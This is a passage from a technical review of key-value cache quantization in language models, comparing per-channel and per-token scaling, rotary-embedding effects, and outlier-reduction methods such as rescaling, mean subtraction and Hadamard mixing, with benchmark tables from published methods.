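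The large channel causes little trouble when it has its own scale because its zero point absorbs any offset shared by all keys. Adding 1,000 to channel 1 in every key would raise the channel's zero point by 1,000 and leave its step at 0.13. When a method quantizes one key at a time, the same offset wastes part of the range, as *FlagRot* (2026) points out. *KVQuant* found that every entry had the same sign in some of the key channels it examined, which agrees with the evidence for a shared offset. Zero lies outside the range of such a channel, so *KVQuant* stores zero points in 16 bits instead of rounding them to a low-bit integer.

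Scales and zero points take up memory too. If they need m bits for each group of g numbers, a B-bit code takes B + m/g bits per number. For example, storing two 16-bit constants for every 32 numbers raises a 2-bit code to 3 bits per number.

### The founding results of 2024

Earlier methods mostly gave each token its own scale, because a new token's key could then go straight into the cache. Two groups independently switched to one scale per key channel. *KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) measured how much rounding changes the attention weights of Llama-2-13B. Averaged over layers and heads, the relative error was 47.0 with keys grouped by token and 9.6 with keys grouped by channel.

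Values, unlike keys, had less error when grouped by token. The relative error in the attention output was 3.55 with values grouped by token and 49.89 with values grouped by channel. Liu and colleagues then tried all four combinations of key and value grouping at 2 bits, in groups of 32 numbers. The table gives scores in percent on CoQA, which tests answers to questions about a passage.

| Keys grouped by | Values grouped by | Llama-2-13B, CoQA | Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | Falcon-7B, CoQA |
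|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit cache | 16-bit cache | 66.4 | 22.7 | 59.8 |
| Channel | Token | 63.5 | 12.2 | 43.9 |
| Token | Token | 52.9 | 4.6 | 25.7 |
| Channel | Channel | 2.9 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Token | Channel | 2.8 | 0.1 | 19.5 |

Grouping keys by channel helped both Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B when values were grouped by token. Grouping values by token is a less general rule. Grouping them by channel instead severely degraded Llama-2-13B's performance, but Falcon-7B, which has a single key head and a single value head per layer, lost only two points when its keys were also grouped by channel.

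*KVQuant* reports the same pattern for LLaMA-7B at 3 bits. Perplexity on WikiText-2 was 5.68 with a 16-bit cache and 10.87 with both keys and values grouped by token. Grouping only the keys by channel lowered it to 7.05, but grouping the values by channel as well raised it to 223.

### Why values need one scale per token

Values have no outlier channels, which explains why grouping them by channel brings no benefit, but not why it does so much harm. In Llama-2-13B, the rounding error in the values was slightly smaller with channel groups (3.73) than with token groups (4.57). The harm appears only when the attention head computes a weighted sum of the values.

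The head's output is the sum Σ_j w_j v_j, so an error in token j's value affects the output in proportion to the token's attention weight w_j. Liu and colleagues point out that most of these weights are close to zero. If the values in each channel shared one scale, unimportant tokens could widen the range and increase the quantization step for the few important ones. Giving each token its own scale avoids this because the step then depends only on that token's entries.

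Attention sinks would be especially vulnerable to quantizing values channel by channel, since their value vectors tend to be small. Suppose a sink receives 90% of the attention and has an entry of 0.02 in some value channel, where ordinary tokens range from −1 to 1. The channel's four levels are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, so the sink's entry rounds to 0.33. This adds an error of 0.28 to the output, while the ordinary tokens together can contribute at most 0.1. Liu and colleagues did not separate sinks from other tokens, so their results do not show how much of the error arises this way.

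Another possible reason, given in *KVQuant*, is that all the errors in one value channel end up in one coordinate of the output, where they may accumulate and disturb later layers.

### Before or after rotation

Grouping by channel depends on each channel staying near one level, and rotation can disrupt this. If a pair's key is (10, 0) for every token before rotation, the cache holds (10 cos nθ, 10 sin nθ) at position n. Yang, Kim and colleagues observed in *No Token Left Behind* (2024) that rotation duplicates outliers in this way.

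How much this widens a channel's range depends on the pair's rotation speed and on how many tokens share a scale. The table gives the widest range that either channel of the constant pair can cover in Llama-2-7B, which has the same rotation speeds as LLaMA-7B. Before rotation, all these ranges would be zero.

| Pair | Over 32 tokens | Over 128 tokens | Over 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 2.4 |
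| 46 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 19.6 |
| 32 | 3.1 | 11.9 | 20 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Grouping rotated keys by channel works because most outlier channels belong to slow pairs. The slowest pair turns by only about 0.015 radians in 128 tokens. In the fastest pair, grouping by channel gains nothing from the shared offset.

*KVQuant* avoids the problem by quantizing keys before rotating them. It uses one scale per channel for the whole text, which gives even slow pairs time to turn if the keys are rotated first. The table gives perplexity for LLaMA-7B with 3-bit keys and values. Values are grouped by token in every case.

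| Keys grouped by | Quantized before rotation | Quantized after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | 6.23 | 7.05 |
| Token | 14.68 | 10.87 |

Quantizing keys before rotation helps when values are grouped by channel but hurts when they are grouped by token. At some positions, rotation spreads an outlier over both channels of its pair. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns (10, 0) into (7.1, 7.1). If the outlier was the token's largest entry, that entry shrinks by 29%, and the token's quantization step shrinks too.

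Whether it is better to quantize keys before or after rotation also depends on what else a method does to them. *KV Cache Offloading for Context-Intensive Tasks* (2026) compares the two orders in a method that first mixes all the channels of a key. On a test of retrieving several planted facts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.4 with quantization before rotation and 93.7 with quantization after it. On turning text into structured data, Qwen3-4B scored 90.8 with quantization before rotation and 91.1 with quantization after it. The order makes little difference here because mixing spreads the outlier across every channel.

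### Buffers and rotation at read time

Grouping by channel is harder during generation, because the model produces one token at a time and the minimum and maximum of a 32-token group aren't known until all 32 tokens exist. Liu and colleagues therefore hold new keys in a 16-bit buffer and quantize them in groups of 32 once 128 have accumulated. They also keep the value vectors of the latest 128 tokens in 16 bits.

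The buffer uses little memory in a long text, and it also improved accuracy on GSM8K. With Llama-2-13B, it raised the score from 12.2% to 20.8%, compared with 22.7% for a 16-bit cache. Much of KIVI's accuracy on this test therefore comes from storing recent tokens exactly, in addition to the choice of groups.

Such a window helps less with information far back in the text. *KVQuant* reports passkey retrieval with a Llama-2-7B model adapted to 32,768 tokens. With KIVI, at an average of 3.05 bits per number, the model found the passkey 68% to 76% of the time across different text lengths. With KVQuant at 2.33 bits, it found the passkey at least 98% of the time. On the harder RULER tasks, however, the model averaged 36.5% with KVQuant at 2.33 bits, 39.8% with KIVI, and 53.7% with KVQuant at 3.33 bits, compared with 56.4% with the 16-bit cache. KVQuant also spaces its quantization levels unevenly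 and stores the most extreme 1% of entries separately, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of quantizing before rotation.

KVQuant sets the scales of the key channels in advance from 16 sample texts, so it doesn't have to wait for a group to fill. At 3 bits, LLaMA-7B's perplexity was 5.94 with these fixed scales and 5.91 with scales computed from the text itself. Both methods gave 5.75 when the most extreme 1% of entries were stored separately. The ranges of key channels evidently change little from text to text, as they would if the model had learned a shared offset.

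A model that stores unrotated keys must rotate every cached key each time it generates a token, instead of rotating each key once. KVQuant dequantizes and rotates the keys in one GPU routine. At 16,384 tokens, multiplying a query by all the 4-bit keys took 126 microseconds, compared with 219 for 16-bit keys that were already rotated. Reading fewer bytes saved more time than the rotation added.

Channel groups are also hard to combine with methods that vary precision from token to token. Yang and colleagues store important tokens in more bits than unimportant ones. They considered giving each key channel its own scale, but this would have required changing how they select important tokens and adding a third level of precision for incoming keys, so they rescaled the channels instead.

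### A few tokens with small keys

A channel group works badly if even one token has a value far from the rest. Suppose a fourth key in the earlier example has 0.1 in the outlier channel, where the other three have 9.8, 10.1 and 10.2. The quantization step grows from 0.13 to 3.4, and all three ordinary entries are rounded to 10.2, so the channel no longer distinguishes A, B and C.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing*, found such tokens in most layers of Llama models. Their keys are small overall, like those of attention sinks, and especially small in the outlier channels. For one head in layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-chat, Su and colleagues divided the range of the largest channel into tenths and counted where the first 1,024 tokens fell. Depending on the dataset, six to nine tokens fell in the lowest four tenths and about 99% fell in the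 upper half. Leaving out those six to nine tokens would shrink the range, and therefore the quantization step, by about 40%.

The same counts also show roughly how much a single outlier channel varies. On one dataset, if the range starts near zero, the ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of roughly a seventh of their mean. The channel is therefore mostly a constant offset, with moderate variation around it. Some of that variation may come from the channel pair's rotation over 1,024 tokens rather than from the tokens' content.

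Before quantizing a group, Su and colleagues' method finds the tokens with the smallest keys, stores up to three of them at full precision, and replaces them in the group with the average of all tokens. The table gives average scores for 2-bit quantization on eight tests of mathematics, reasoning and programming.

| Model | 16-bit cache | KIVI | Small-key tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.65 | 22.14 | 23.90 |
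| Llama-2-13B-chat | 31.04 | 28.14 | 30.51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.42 | 48.16 | 56.70 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 44.55 | 38.26 | 41.79 |

Keeping a single token exact raised Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score from 62.1% to 71.8%, and keeping six exact added only 0.4 points more. Including its scales and exact tokens, the cache took up about 2.5 bits per number, less than a sixth of its 16-bit size.

The baseline in this comparison used groups of 128 tokens, whereas Liu and colleagues normally used 32. Smaller groups limit the error one token can cause. On RULER, the new method raised Llama-3-8B's score from 82.8% to 86.8% with groups of 128, but only from 92.0% to 92.6% with groups of 32. Smaller groups need more memory for scales and zero points, so keeping a few tokens exact is useful mainly because it makes larger groups practical.

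The step size is probably not the only reason these tokens matter. *KVQuant* had already shown that keeping just the first token in 16 bits lowers Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 16.6 to 7.0 at 2 bits. It attributes the improvement to the large amount of attention the first token receives, which makes errors in its key and value especially harmful. But the method also leaves that token out when it sets the scales of the key channels, so the result fits both explanations.

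### More bits for selected channels

Giving each channel its own scale keeps an outlier from damaging its neighbors, but rounding errors in some channels still do more harm than in others. An error Δk_c in key channel c changes the attention score by q_c Δk_c / √d, as *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) emphasizes. If errors are spread evenly over a step of size s_c, the channel adds on average

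q_c² s_c² / (12d)

to the squared error of the score. The channels that need precision are those where a wide range meets a large query entry.

Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kitty*, measured this sensitivity in layer 10 of Qwen3-8B. They rounded one key channel at a time to 2 bits, left the others intact, and recorded the change in attention. A small fraction of channels caused much larger errors than the rest, and the same channels stood out in every query head that shared the key head.

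Repeating that measurement while a model runs would be too slow, so the method ranks channels by average key magnitude instead. It stores the top 12.5% or 25% of channels in 4 bits and the rest in 2 bits, for an average of 2.25 or 2.5 bits per key entry, not counting scales and zero points. It stores values in 2 bits and keeps the first 32 tokens in 16 bits. The table gives average scores on GSM8K, algebra, programming and graduate-level science questions.

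| Model | 16-bit cache | KIVI, 2 bits | KIVI, first 32 tokens exact | 12.5% of channels in 4 bits | 25% of channels in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.15 | 61.39 | 69.80 | 74.97 | 76.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.70 | 43.55 | 48.89 | 51.84 | 52.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 73.89 | 71.03 | 73.56 | 73.53 | 73.86 |

In the two smaller models, keeping the first 32 tokens exact recovers just over half of the loss, and giving large channels extra bits recovers most of the rest. In the 70-billion-parameter model, keeping the first tokens exact accounts for nearly all of the recovery.

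Magnitude is an imperfect guide to sensitivity. A channel that was exactly 10 for every token would rank near the top but have no rounding error. Still, Xia and colleagues found that choosing channels by magnitude worked much better than choosing them at random, so large key channels must also tend to vary or to be multiplied by large query entries. This doesn't show that their variation carries content, because rounding adds noise to the scores whether the variation comes from differences between tokens or from the rotation of the channel's pair. Liang and colleagues describe another method, MixKVQ, that also takes query magnitude into account, which matches the formula more closely.

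Extra precision was more useful in keys than in values. With the first 32 tokens left unquantized, Qwen3-8B scored 87.9% on algebra with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values, but 82.5% with 2-bit keys and 4-bit values. On GSM8K, the scores were 94.0% and 90.1%, respectively.

### Returning to one scale per token

Some hardware is better suited to scales shared across a token's channels. The 4-bit routines that Du and colleagues use require this layout, so outliers cause the original problem again unless a method first makes the channels more alike.

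*Dual-QK* (Whang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies one matrix to the keys and a compensating matrix to the queries, so that dot products stay the same before rounding. The new key channels are more similar in size, and the method orders them by how large the queries usually are in each. It then quantizes each token's key to 2 bits with a single scale, except for the leading channel, which stays in 16 bits and does not affect the step size. Each new channel combines many old ones, so the leading channel does not correspond to any one outlier channel of the original head.

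At a context of 128,000 tokens, the whole cache averages 2.34 bits per number, compared with 3.01 for KIVI. In the main tests, both methods also skipped the 40% of channels with the smallest query entries at each step, while the 16-bit model skipped none.

| Model | HumanEval, 16-bit | HumanEval, KIVI | HumanEval, Dual-QK | AIME 2025, 16-bit | AIME 2025, KIVI | AIME 2025, Dual-QK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
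| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.7 | 55.2 | 64.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 96.2 | 88.4 | 95.0 | 74.7 | 42.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.1 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 65.3 | 47.3 | 53.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning | 96.3 | 92.3 | 96.3 | 43.3 | 27.8 | 37.8 |

One scale per token can therefore match or beat one scale per channel, at least when the keys are reshaped first. The comparison somewhat favors Dual-QK, because its matrices concentrate the queries in a few channels to make skipping safe, and KIVI does not do this. Without skipping, Dual-QK averaged 69.5% over five tests on Qwen3-8B, compared with 71.6% for the 16-bit cache, but Whang and colleagues report no KIVI score for that setting.

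The protected channel still has to be handled separately. Rounding it with the others lowered Qwen3-8B's HumanEval score from 90.6% to 71.5%. Queries are largest in this channel, so rounding errors there change the attention scores the most. Its large values would also make the rounding step coarser for the other 127 channels.

Dual-QK also has to account for rotation, because its fixed matrices come from texts of 2,048 tokens and rotated keys have different values at later positions. It divides the context into blocks of 2,048 positions and rotates each key back by the angle of its block's first position, so every stored key has an effective position below 2,048. To compensate, the model adjusts the current query once for each block. At 131,072 tokens, this means adjusting 64 queries per head for every new token, whereas KVQuant has to rotate 131,072 keys. When the keys were not rotated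 back, the HumanEval score fell to 51.4%.

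## Ways to shrink the outliers before quantizing

Methods such as KIVI can give each key channel its own scale because they convert the stored keys back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying them by the query. Recent chips can multiply 4-bit numbers directly, which is faster but restricts how the numbers can share scales. Suppose a query has integer codes a_c and scale s, and the key of token j has codes b_jc. With one scale t_j for the whole key, the score is

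s · t_j · Σ_c a_c b_jc

The hardware can add up the products of the codes and apply the scales once at the end. If every channel had its own scale t_c, the score would be s · Σ_c t_c a_c b_jc, and the hardware would have to scale each product before adding it.

The 4-bit formats NVFP4 and MXFP4 allow slightly more freedom because they give each token several scales, one for every 16 neighboring channels in NVFP4 and one for every 32 in MXFP4. Du and colleagues point out that an outlier still makes the rest of its block less accurate. The largest entry in a block is scaled to 6, and the smallest nonzero code is 0.5, so any entry that scales to less than 0.25, which is 1/24 of the largest, rounds to zero. If the outlier is 10, every entry smaller than about 0.42 in magnitude is lost. In the split layout, the neighbors of a slow outlier channel are mostly other slow channels, which retrieval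 heads appear to rely on.

Rescaling, mean subtraction and orthogonal mixing all make the channels more even before rounding. In exact arithmetic, none of them changes the attention weights.

### Rescaling

Rescaling moves a channel's size from the keys to the queries. For any nonzero factors λ_c,

Σ_c q_c k_c = Σ_c (λ_c q_c)(k_c / λ_c)

In the earlier 2-bit example with three keys, rounding with one scale per token changed the attention weights from 0.66, 0.01 and 0.33 to 0.34, 0.19 and 0.47. Dividing the large first key channel by 10 before rounding, and multiplying the first query channel by 10, gives weights of 0.70, less than 0.01, and 0.30.

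*QServe* divides each key channel by the square root of its largest magnitude. This reduces a peak of 10 to about 3.2 and leaves a peak of 1 unchanged. It multiplies the matching query channels by the same factor, but keeps queries in 16 bits, so the larger query channels cause no rounding problem.

To avoid extra work at run time, they build the factors into the query and key matrices, which act before rotation. This is exact only if both channels of a rotary pair have the same factor. Let R rotate a pair by the angle t, and let Λ multiply its two channels by λ_1 and λ_2. The score becomes (Λq) · R(Λ^(−1)k), so the matrix between the original query and key is

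| ΛRΛ^(−1) | First key channel | Second key channel |
|---|---|---|
| First query channel | cos t | −(λ_1/λ_2) sin t |
| Second query channel | (λ_2/λ_1) sin t | cos t |

This equals R at every angle only if λ_1 = λ_2. If λ_1 were ten times λ_2, one of the sine terms would be ten times too large and the other ten times too small. Lin and colleagues therefore use one factor for both channels, based on whichever reaches the larger magnitude. If only one channel has an outlier, the other is shrunk unnecessarily and rounded more coarsely relative to its size.

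In Llama-2-7B, storing keys and values in 4 bits raised perplexity by 0.14, and rescaling the keys removed 0.05 of that increase. Some of the remaining increase comes from the values, which the rescaling does not change.

### Rescaling when queries are also rounded

*HiFA4* rounds both queries and keys to 4 bits, so it has to balance the two. Dong and colleagues apply the factors after rotation, which allows the channels of a pair to have different ones. If K_c and Q_c are the largest magnitudes of channel c in sample data, the factor is

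λ_c = K_c^α / Q_c^(1−α)

After rescaling, the key channel reaches (K_c Q_c)^(1−α) and the query channel (K_c Q_c)^α. With α = 0.5, both reach √(K_c Q_c). In the first layer of Qwen3-8B, this reduces the largest key magnitude from 221 to about 59.

Rescaling does not change the product K_c Q_c, so it cannot shrink an outlier that is equally large in queries and keys. *SageAttention2* rejects rescaling for this reason, having found large outliers in both. The same objection applies to the video generators in *RotateAttention*.

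Dong and colleagues counted how often 4-bit attention changed Qwen3-8B's answers to 14,042 MMLU questions.

| Attention method | Changed answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding only | 2,283 | 16.3% |
| Query average subtracted | 1,595 | 11.4% |
| Query average subtracted, rescaling | 1,279 | 9.1% |
| Query average subtracted, matched normalization | 1,476 | 10.5% |
| All three corrections | 1,146 | 8.2% |

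Rescaling reduces the number of changed answers by 20% to 22%, depending on whether matched normalization is also used. Matched normalization divides by the sum of the rounded attention weights, so that the weights applied to the values add up to one. The larger drop comes from subtracting the query average. *HiFA4* computes this average over the channels of a single query, and adds the missing part of the score back in 16 bits. Subtracting one number from all channels cannot remove a single large channel, so more than half of the total improvement provides little evidence about outlier channels.

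The rescaling factors are fixed, but rotary embedding rotates each pair of channels by an angle that depends on the token's position. In Qwen3-8B, pair 51, which has large values, rotates by 31 degrees over 32,768 tokens, enough to move about half of an outlier's size into the pair's other channel. The full method's relative error in the attention output was still about 12% at both 4,000 and 40,000 tokens, compared with 52% and 63% for 4-bit rounding alone.

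*HiFA4* rescales only if the largest key entry is at least six times the 99th percentile and at least twice the largest query entry. Three of the five models fail this test. The last two columns show the number of questions that a model answers correctly at full precision but not with 4-bit attention.

| Model | Largest key entry / 99th percentile | Largest key entry / largest query entry | Rescaling | Answers lost, 4-bit only | Answers lost, *HiFA4* |
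|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.15 | 14.47 | α = 0.5 | 1,071 | 465 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 8.11 | 2.17 | α = 0.25 | 445 | 323 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.78 | 2.70 | Off | 976 | 468 |
| Phi-4B | 3.69 | 1.50 | Off | 943 | 493 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.56 | 1.63 | Off | 696 | 408 |

Dong and colleagues argue that rescaling the other three models would enlarge the queries without helping the keys enough. They chose the thresholds to fit these five models. In Llama 3.1, they also tried α from 0.05 to 0.35 and found no improvement, but this is weak evidence that its outliers are too diffuse for rescaling. By their formula, a small α evens out the queries and makes the keys less even. Suppose an outlier channel reaches 10 in the keys and 5 in the queries, while ordinary channels reach 1 in both. The key channel would grow to 12.7 with α = 0.35 and to 41 with α = 0.05. It would shrink only if α were above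 about 0.41, and α = 0.5 would reduce it to 7.1.

### Subtracting the mean

*SageAttention* (Zhang et al.) subtracts the average rotated key from every key before rounding. The subtraction itself doesn't change the attention weights. In the example with three keys, rounding after this step gives attention weights of 0.68, 0.01 and 0.31, which are close to the exact ones, and the query doesn't get larger.

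At 8 bits, the benefit of subtracting the mean depends on the model. Rounding queries and keys with one scale per token cut a quality score for the video generator CogVideoX from 3.77 to 1.92, and subtracting the mean brought it back to 3.73. Llama's perplexity was 5.82 in all three cases. An outlier of 10 still leaves steps of only 0.08 at 8 bits, small enough for most of the other channels.

At 4 bits, language models are affected too. In *SageAttention2*, Zhang and colleagues report that Llama 3 scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, when all queries shared one 4-bit scale and all keys another. They therefore subtract a mean from the queries as well. Softmax cancels the subtraction from the keys but not the one from the queries. If q̄ is the mean query and k̄ the mean key, the method has to add

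q̄ · (k_j − k̄)

to token j's score. Subtracting both means worked best in their tests, and subtracting only the query mean worked better than subtracting only the key mean. This is consistent with the tight clusters that queries form in Llama 3.

*MpFA* subtracts both means, rounds queries and keys to NVFP4, and keeps attention weights and values in 8 bits. Deng and colleagues tested it on two models and measured the following accuracies, in percent.

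| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, 16-bit | 4-bit queries and keys | Means subtracted | Qwen3-14B, 16-bit | 4-bit queries and keys | Means subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.5 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 78.7 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| HellaSwag | 78.5 | 76.5 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.2 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.1 | 65.3 | 73.6 | 88.7 | 87.7 | 88.2 |
| RULER-QA, 64,000 tokens | 62.4 | 53.3 | 57.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 60.7 |

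Subtracting the means recovered 62.5% of the lost accuracy, averaged over the ten comparisons. In a separate test with 8-bit attention, accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the original everywhere, so most of the loss comes from the 4-bit queries and keys. The recovery suggests that a large part of the outliers is shared across tokens, since subtracting a mean cannot remove anything that varies between them. But it does not measure the shared fraction directly, because accuracy is not proportional to rounding error and 4-bit quantization would lose some precision even if the channels were perfectly even.

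Recovery was lowest on RULER-QA, at 49% for Llama and 24% for Qwen3. Deng and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate over many attention steps. Rotation may also contribute, because the average of the rotated keys preserves less of the shared offset in longer texts. In Llama 2's pair 46, the preserved share falls from 98% over 512 tokens to 15% over 4,096. Using a different mean for each stretch of text would capture more of the offset, but it would shift the attention scores of different keys by different amounts, which softmax would not cancel.

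Subtracting the mean generally helps, but attention sinks are an exception. If a sink's key lies near the origin, the subtraction turns it into a large vector pointing opposite the mean, with an outlier in the same channel. When each token has its own scale, this affects only the sink's key, but errors in that key are especially harmful. Du and colleagues keep the first 16 tokens in 16 bits, which avoids the problem for sinks at the start of the text.

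### Mixing the channels

Orthogonal mixing multiplies queries and keys by a matrix H that preserves lengths and angles:

(Hq) · (Hk) = q · HᵀHk = q · k

A common choice is the Walsh–Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. It spreads an outlier of size M over all d channels, with size M/√d in each. In a head with 128 channels, an outlier of 10 contributes only 0.88 or −0.88 to each mixed channel. Its regular structure also allows a fast algorithm that needs 896 additions and subtractions for 128 channels, instead of about 16,000 for direct multiplication.

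After mixing, a head that had one outlier channel has none, and none of its values would count as massive under Jin and colleagues' fivefold test. Its attention weights stay the same because mixing preserves the dot products of queries and keys. Overwriting a large entry, by contrast, removes its contribution to the score. The collapse that Jin and colleagues observed after overwriting such entries therefore shows that the model needs those contributions, but not that they must be concentrated in a few channels.

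The mixing matrix H combines pairs that rotary embedding turns at different speeds, so mixing a key before rotation gives a different result from mixing it afterward. A method can rotate the queries and keys first and then mix both, as *BitDecoding-FP4* does. It can also mix and store the unrotated keys, but it must then undo the mixing and apply the rotation each time it reads them.

*RotateKV* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the second order. It builds the mixing into the key matrix, so only the reverse step takes extra time. Because the method separates the heads again before computing scores, it can also mix several heads together. Mixing four at a time lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity at 2 bits from 7.81 to 6.99, with 29% more arithmetic. The final multiplication uses restored keys instead of low-bit ones, so *RotateKV* saves memory but does not use the fast 4-bit hardware.

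They also compared several ways to prepare keys for rounding with scales that run across a token's channels. The table gives Llama-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2, which is 5.47 with a 16-bit cache.

| Preparation | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | 5.71 | 6.65 | 16.97 |
| Mixing | 5.62 | 6.16 | 8.05 |
| Sorting | 5.73 | 6.47 | 8.26 |
| Rescaling, then mixing | 5.61 | 6.02 | 6.83 |
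| Mixing, then sorting | 5.63 | 6.07 | 6.33 |

At 4 bits the methods perform about equally well, but at 2 bits rescaling alone does far worse than the others. Sorting puts channels with similar average values in the same group, so they share a scale and a zero point. The order comes from sample texts and stays the same for every token.

Sorting after mixing works for much the same reason as subtracting a mean. Mixing turns the shared offset into a fixed set of positive and negative shifts, and sorting puts channels with similar shifts in the same group, where the zero point can absorb them. A fixed order helps only because channel averages are stable from token to token.

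This also explains why sorting helps less after rotation. With unrotated keys, adding sorting to mixing reduced the mean squared error at 2 bits from 0.632 to 0.247. With rotated keys, it reduced the error only from 0.670 to 0.605, because the offset changes with position and no single order suits every token. Mixing alone is almost as accurate after rotation as before it, so the extra improvement with unrotated keys comes mainly from the shared offset.

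The complete method also identifies attention sinks by their massive activations and keeps them in high precision. It averages 2.25 bits per number. Su and colleagues compared it on GSM8K with KIVI at 2.50 bits.

| Model | 16-bit cache | KIVI | *RotateKV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.18 | 13.19 | 13.95 |
| Llama-2-13B | 25.40 | 24.64 | 25.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.33 | 43.44 | 50.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.68 | 39.12 | 42.99 |

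### Combining mean subtraction and mixing

TurboQuant, a method by Zandieh and colleagues, mixes channels with a random rotation and then rounds them using a codebook of permitted values. It does not require identifying which channels are large. *BitDecoding-FP4* first subtracts a fixed mean from the rotated keys and then mixes queries and keys with a Walsh–Hadamard matrix. Du and colleagues compared the two methods on seven tests covering long texts, mathematics, programming and science. They switched off TurboQuant's option to use different precisions in different layers.

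| Cache | Qwen3-4B, average score | Qwen3-30B-A3B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 67.69 | 73.15 |
| NVFP4 without corrections | 59.19 | 67.25 |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit | 62.56 | 71.36 |
| *BitDecoding-FP4*, NVFP4 | 67.27 | 72.74 |

*BitDecoding-FP4* lost less than half a point on average, but changes to the keys account for only part of its advantage. With NVFP4 queries and keys, 60% of the error in the attention scores came from rounding the queries. The method represents each query as the sum of two 4-bit vectors, which reduces this share to about 1%. It also rounds small attention weights more carefully.

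Du and colleagues removed one step at a time to isolate the effect of how the keys are treated. The table shows how much each removal increased the divergence between Qwen3-4B's predictions with the compressed cache and its predictions with a 16-bit cache. MRCR tests retrieval from long conversations.

| Step removed | NVFP4, MRCR | NVFP4, AIME 2024 | MXFP4, MRCR | MXFP4, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
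| Mean subtraction | 208% | 72% | 394% | 221% |
| Mixing | 74% | 45% | 194% | 206% |
| Search for the best scale | 23% | 19% | 26% | 46% |

Removing mean subtraction did the most harm in all four columns, even with the mixing step still in place. Mixing spreads a large offset across the channels but does not remove it. For example, an offset of length 40 spread evenly over 128 channels would still add about 3.5 or −3.5 to each. The damage was greater with MXFP4, whose blocks are twice as long and whose scales must be powers of two.

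Mixing may still help after mean subtraction because keys differ between tokens, because the shared offset rotates with position, or both. An experiment could separate these causes by subtracting the mean key μ before applying the rotary embedding, which removes the offset at every position, and then adding μ's contribution, q_m · R_(j−m)μ, back to each score in high precision. Calculating this term doesn't require reading the stored keys. If mixing still improved accuracy, the remaining outliers would have to come from differences between tokens.
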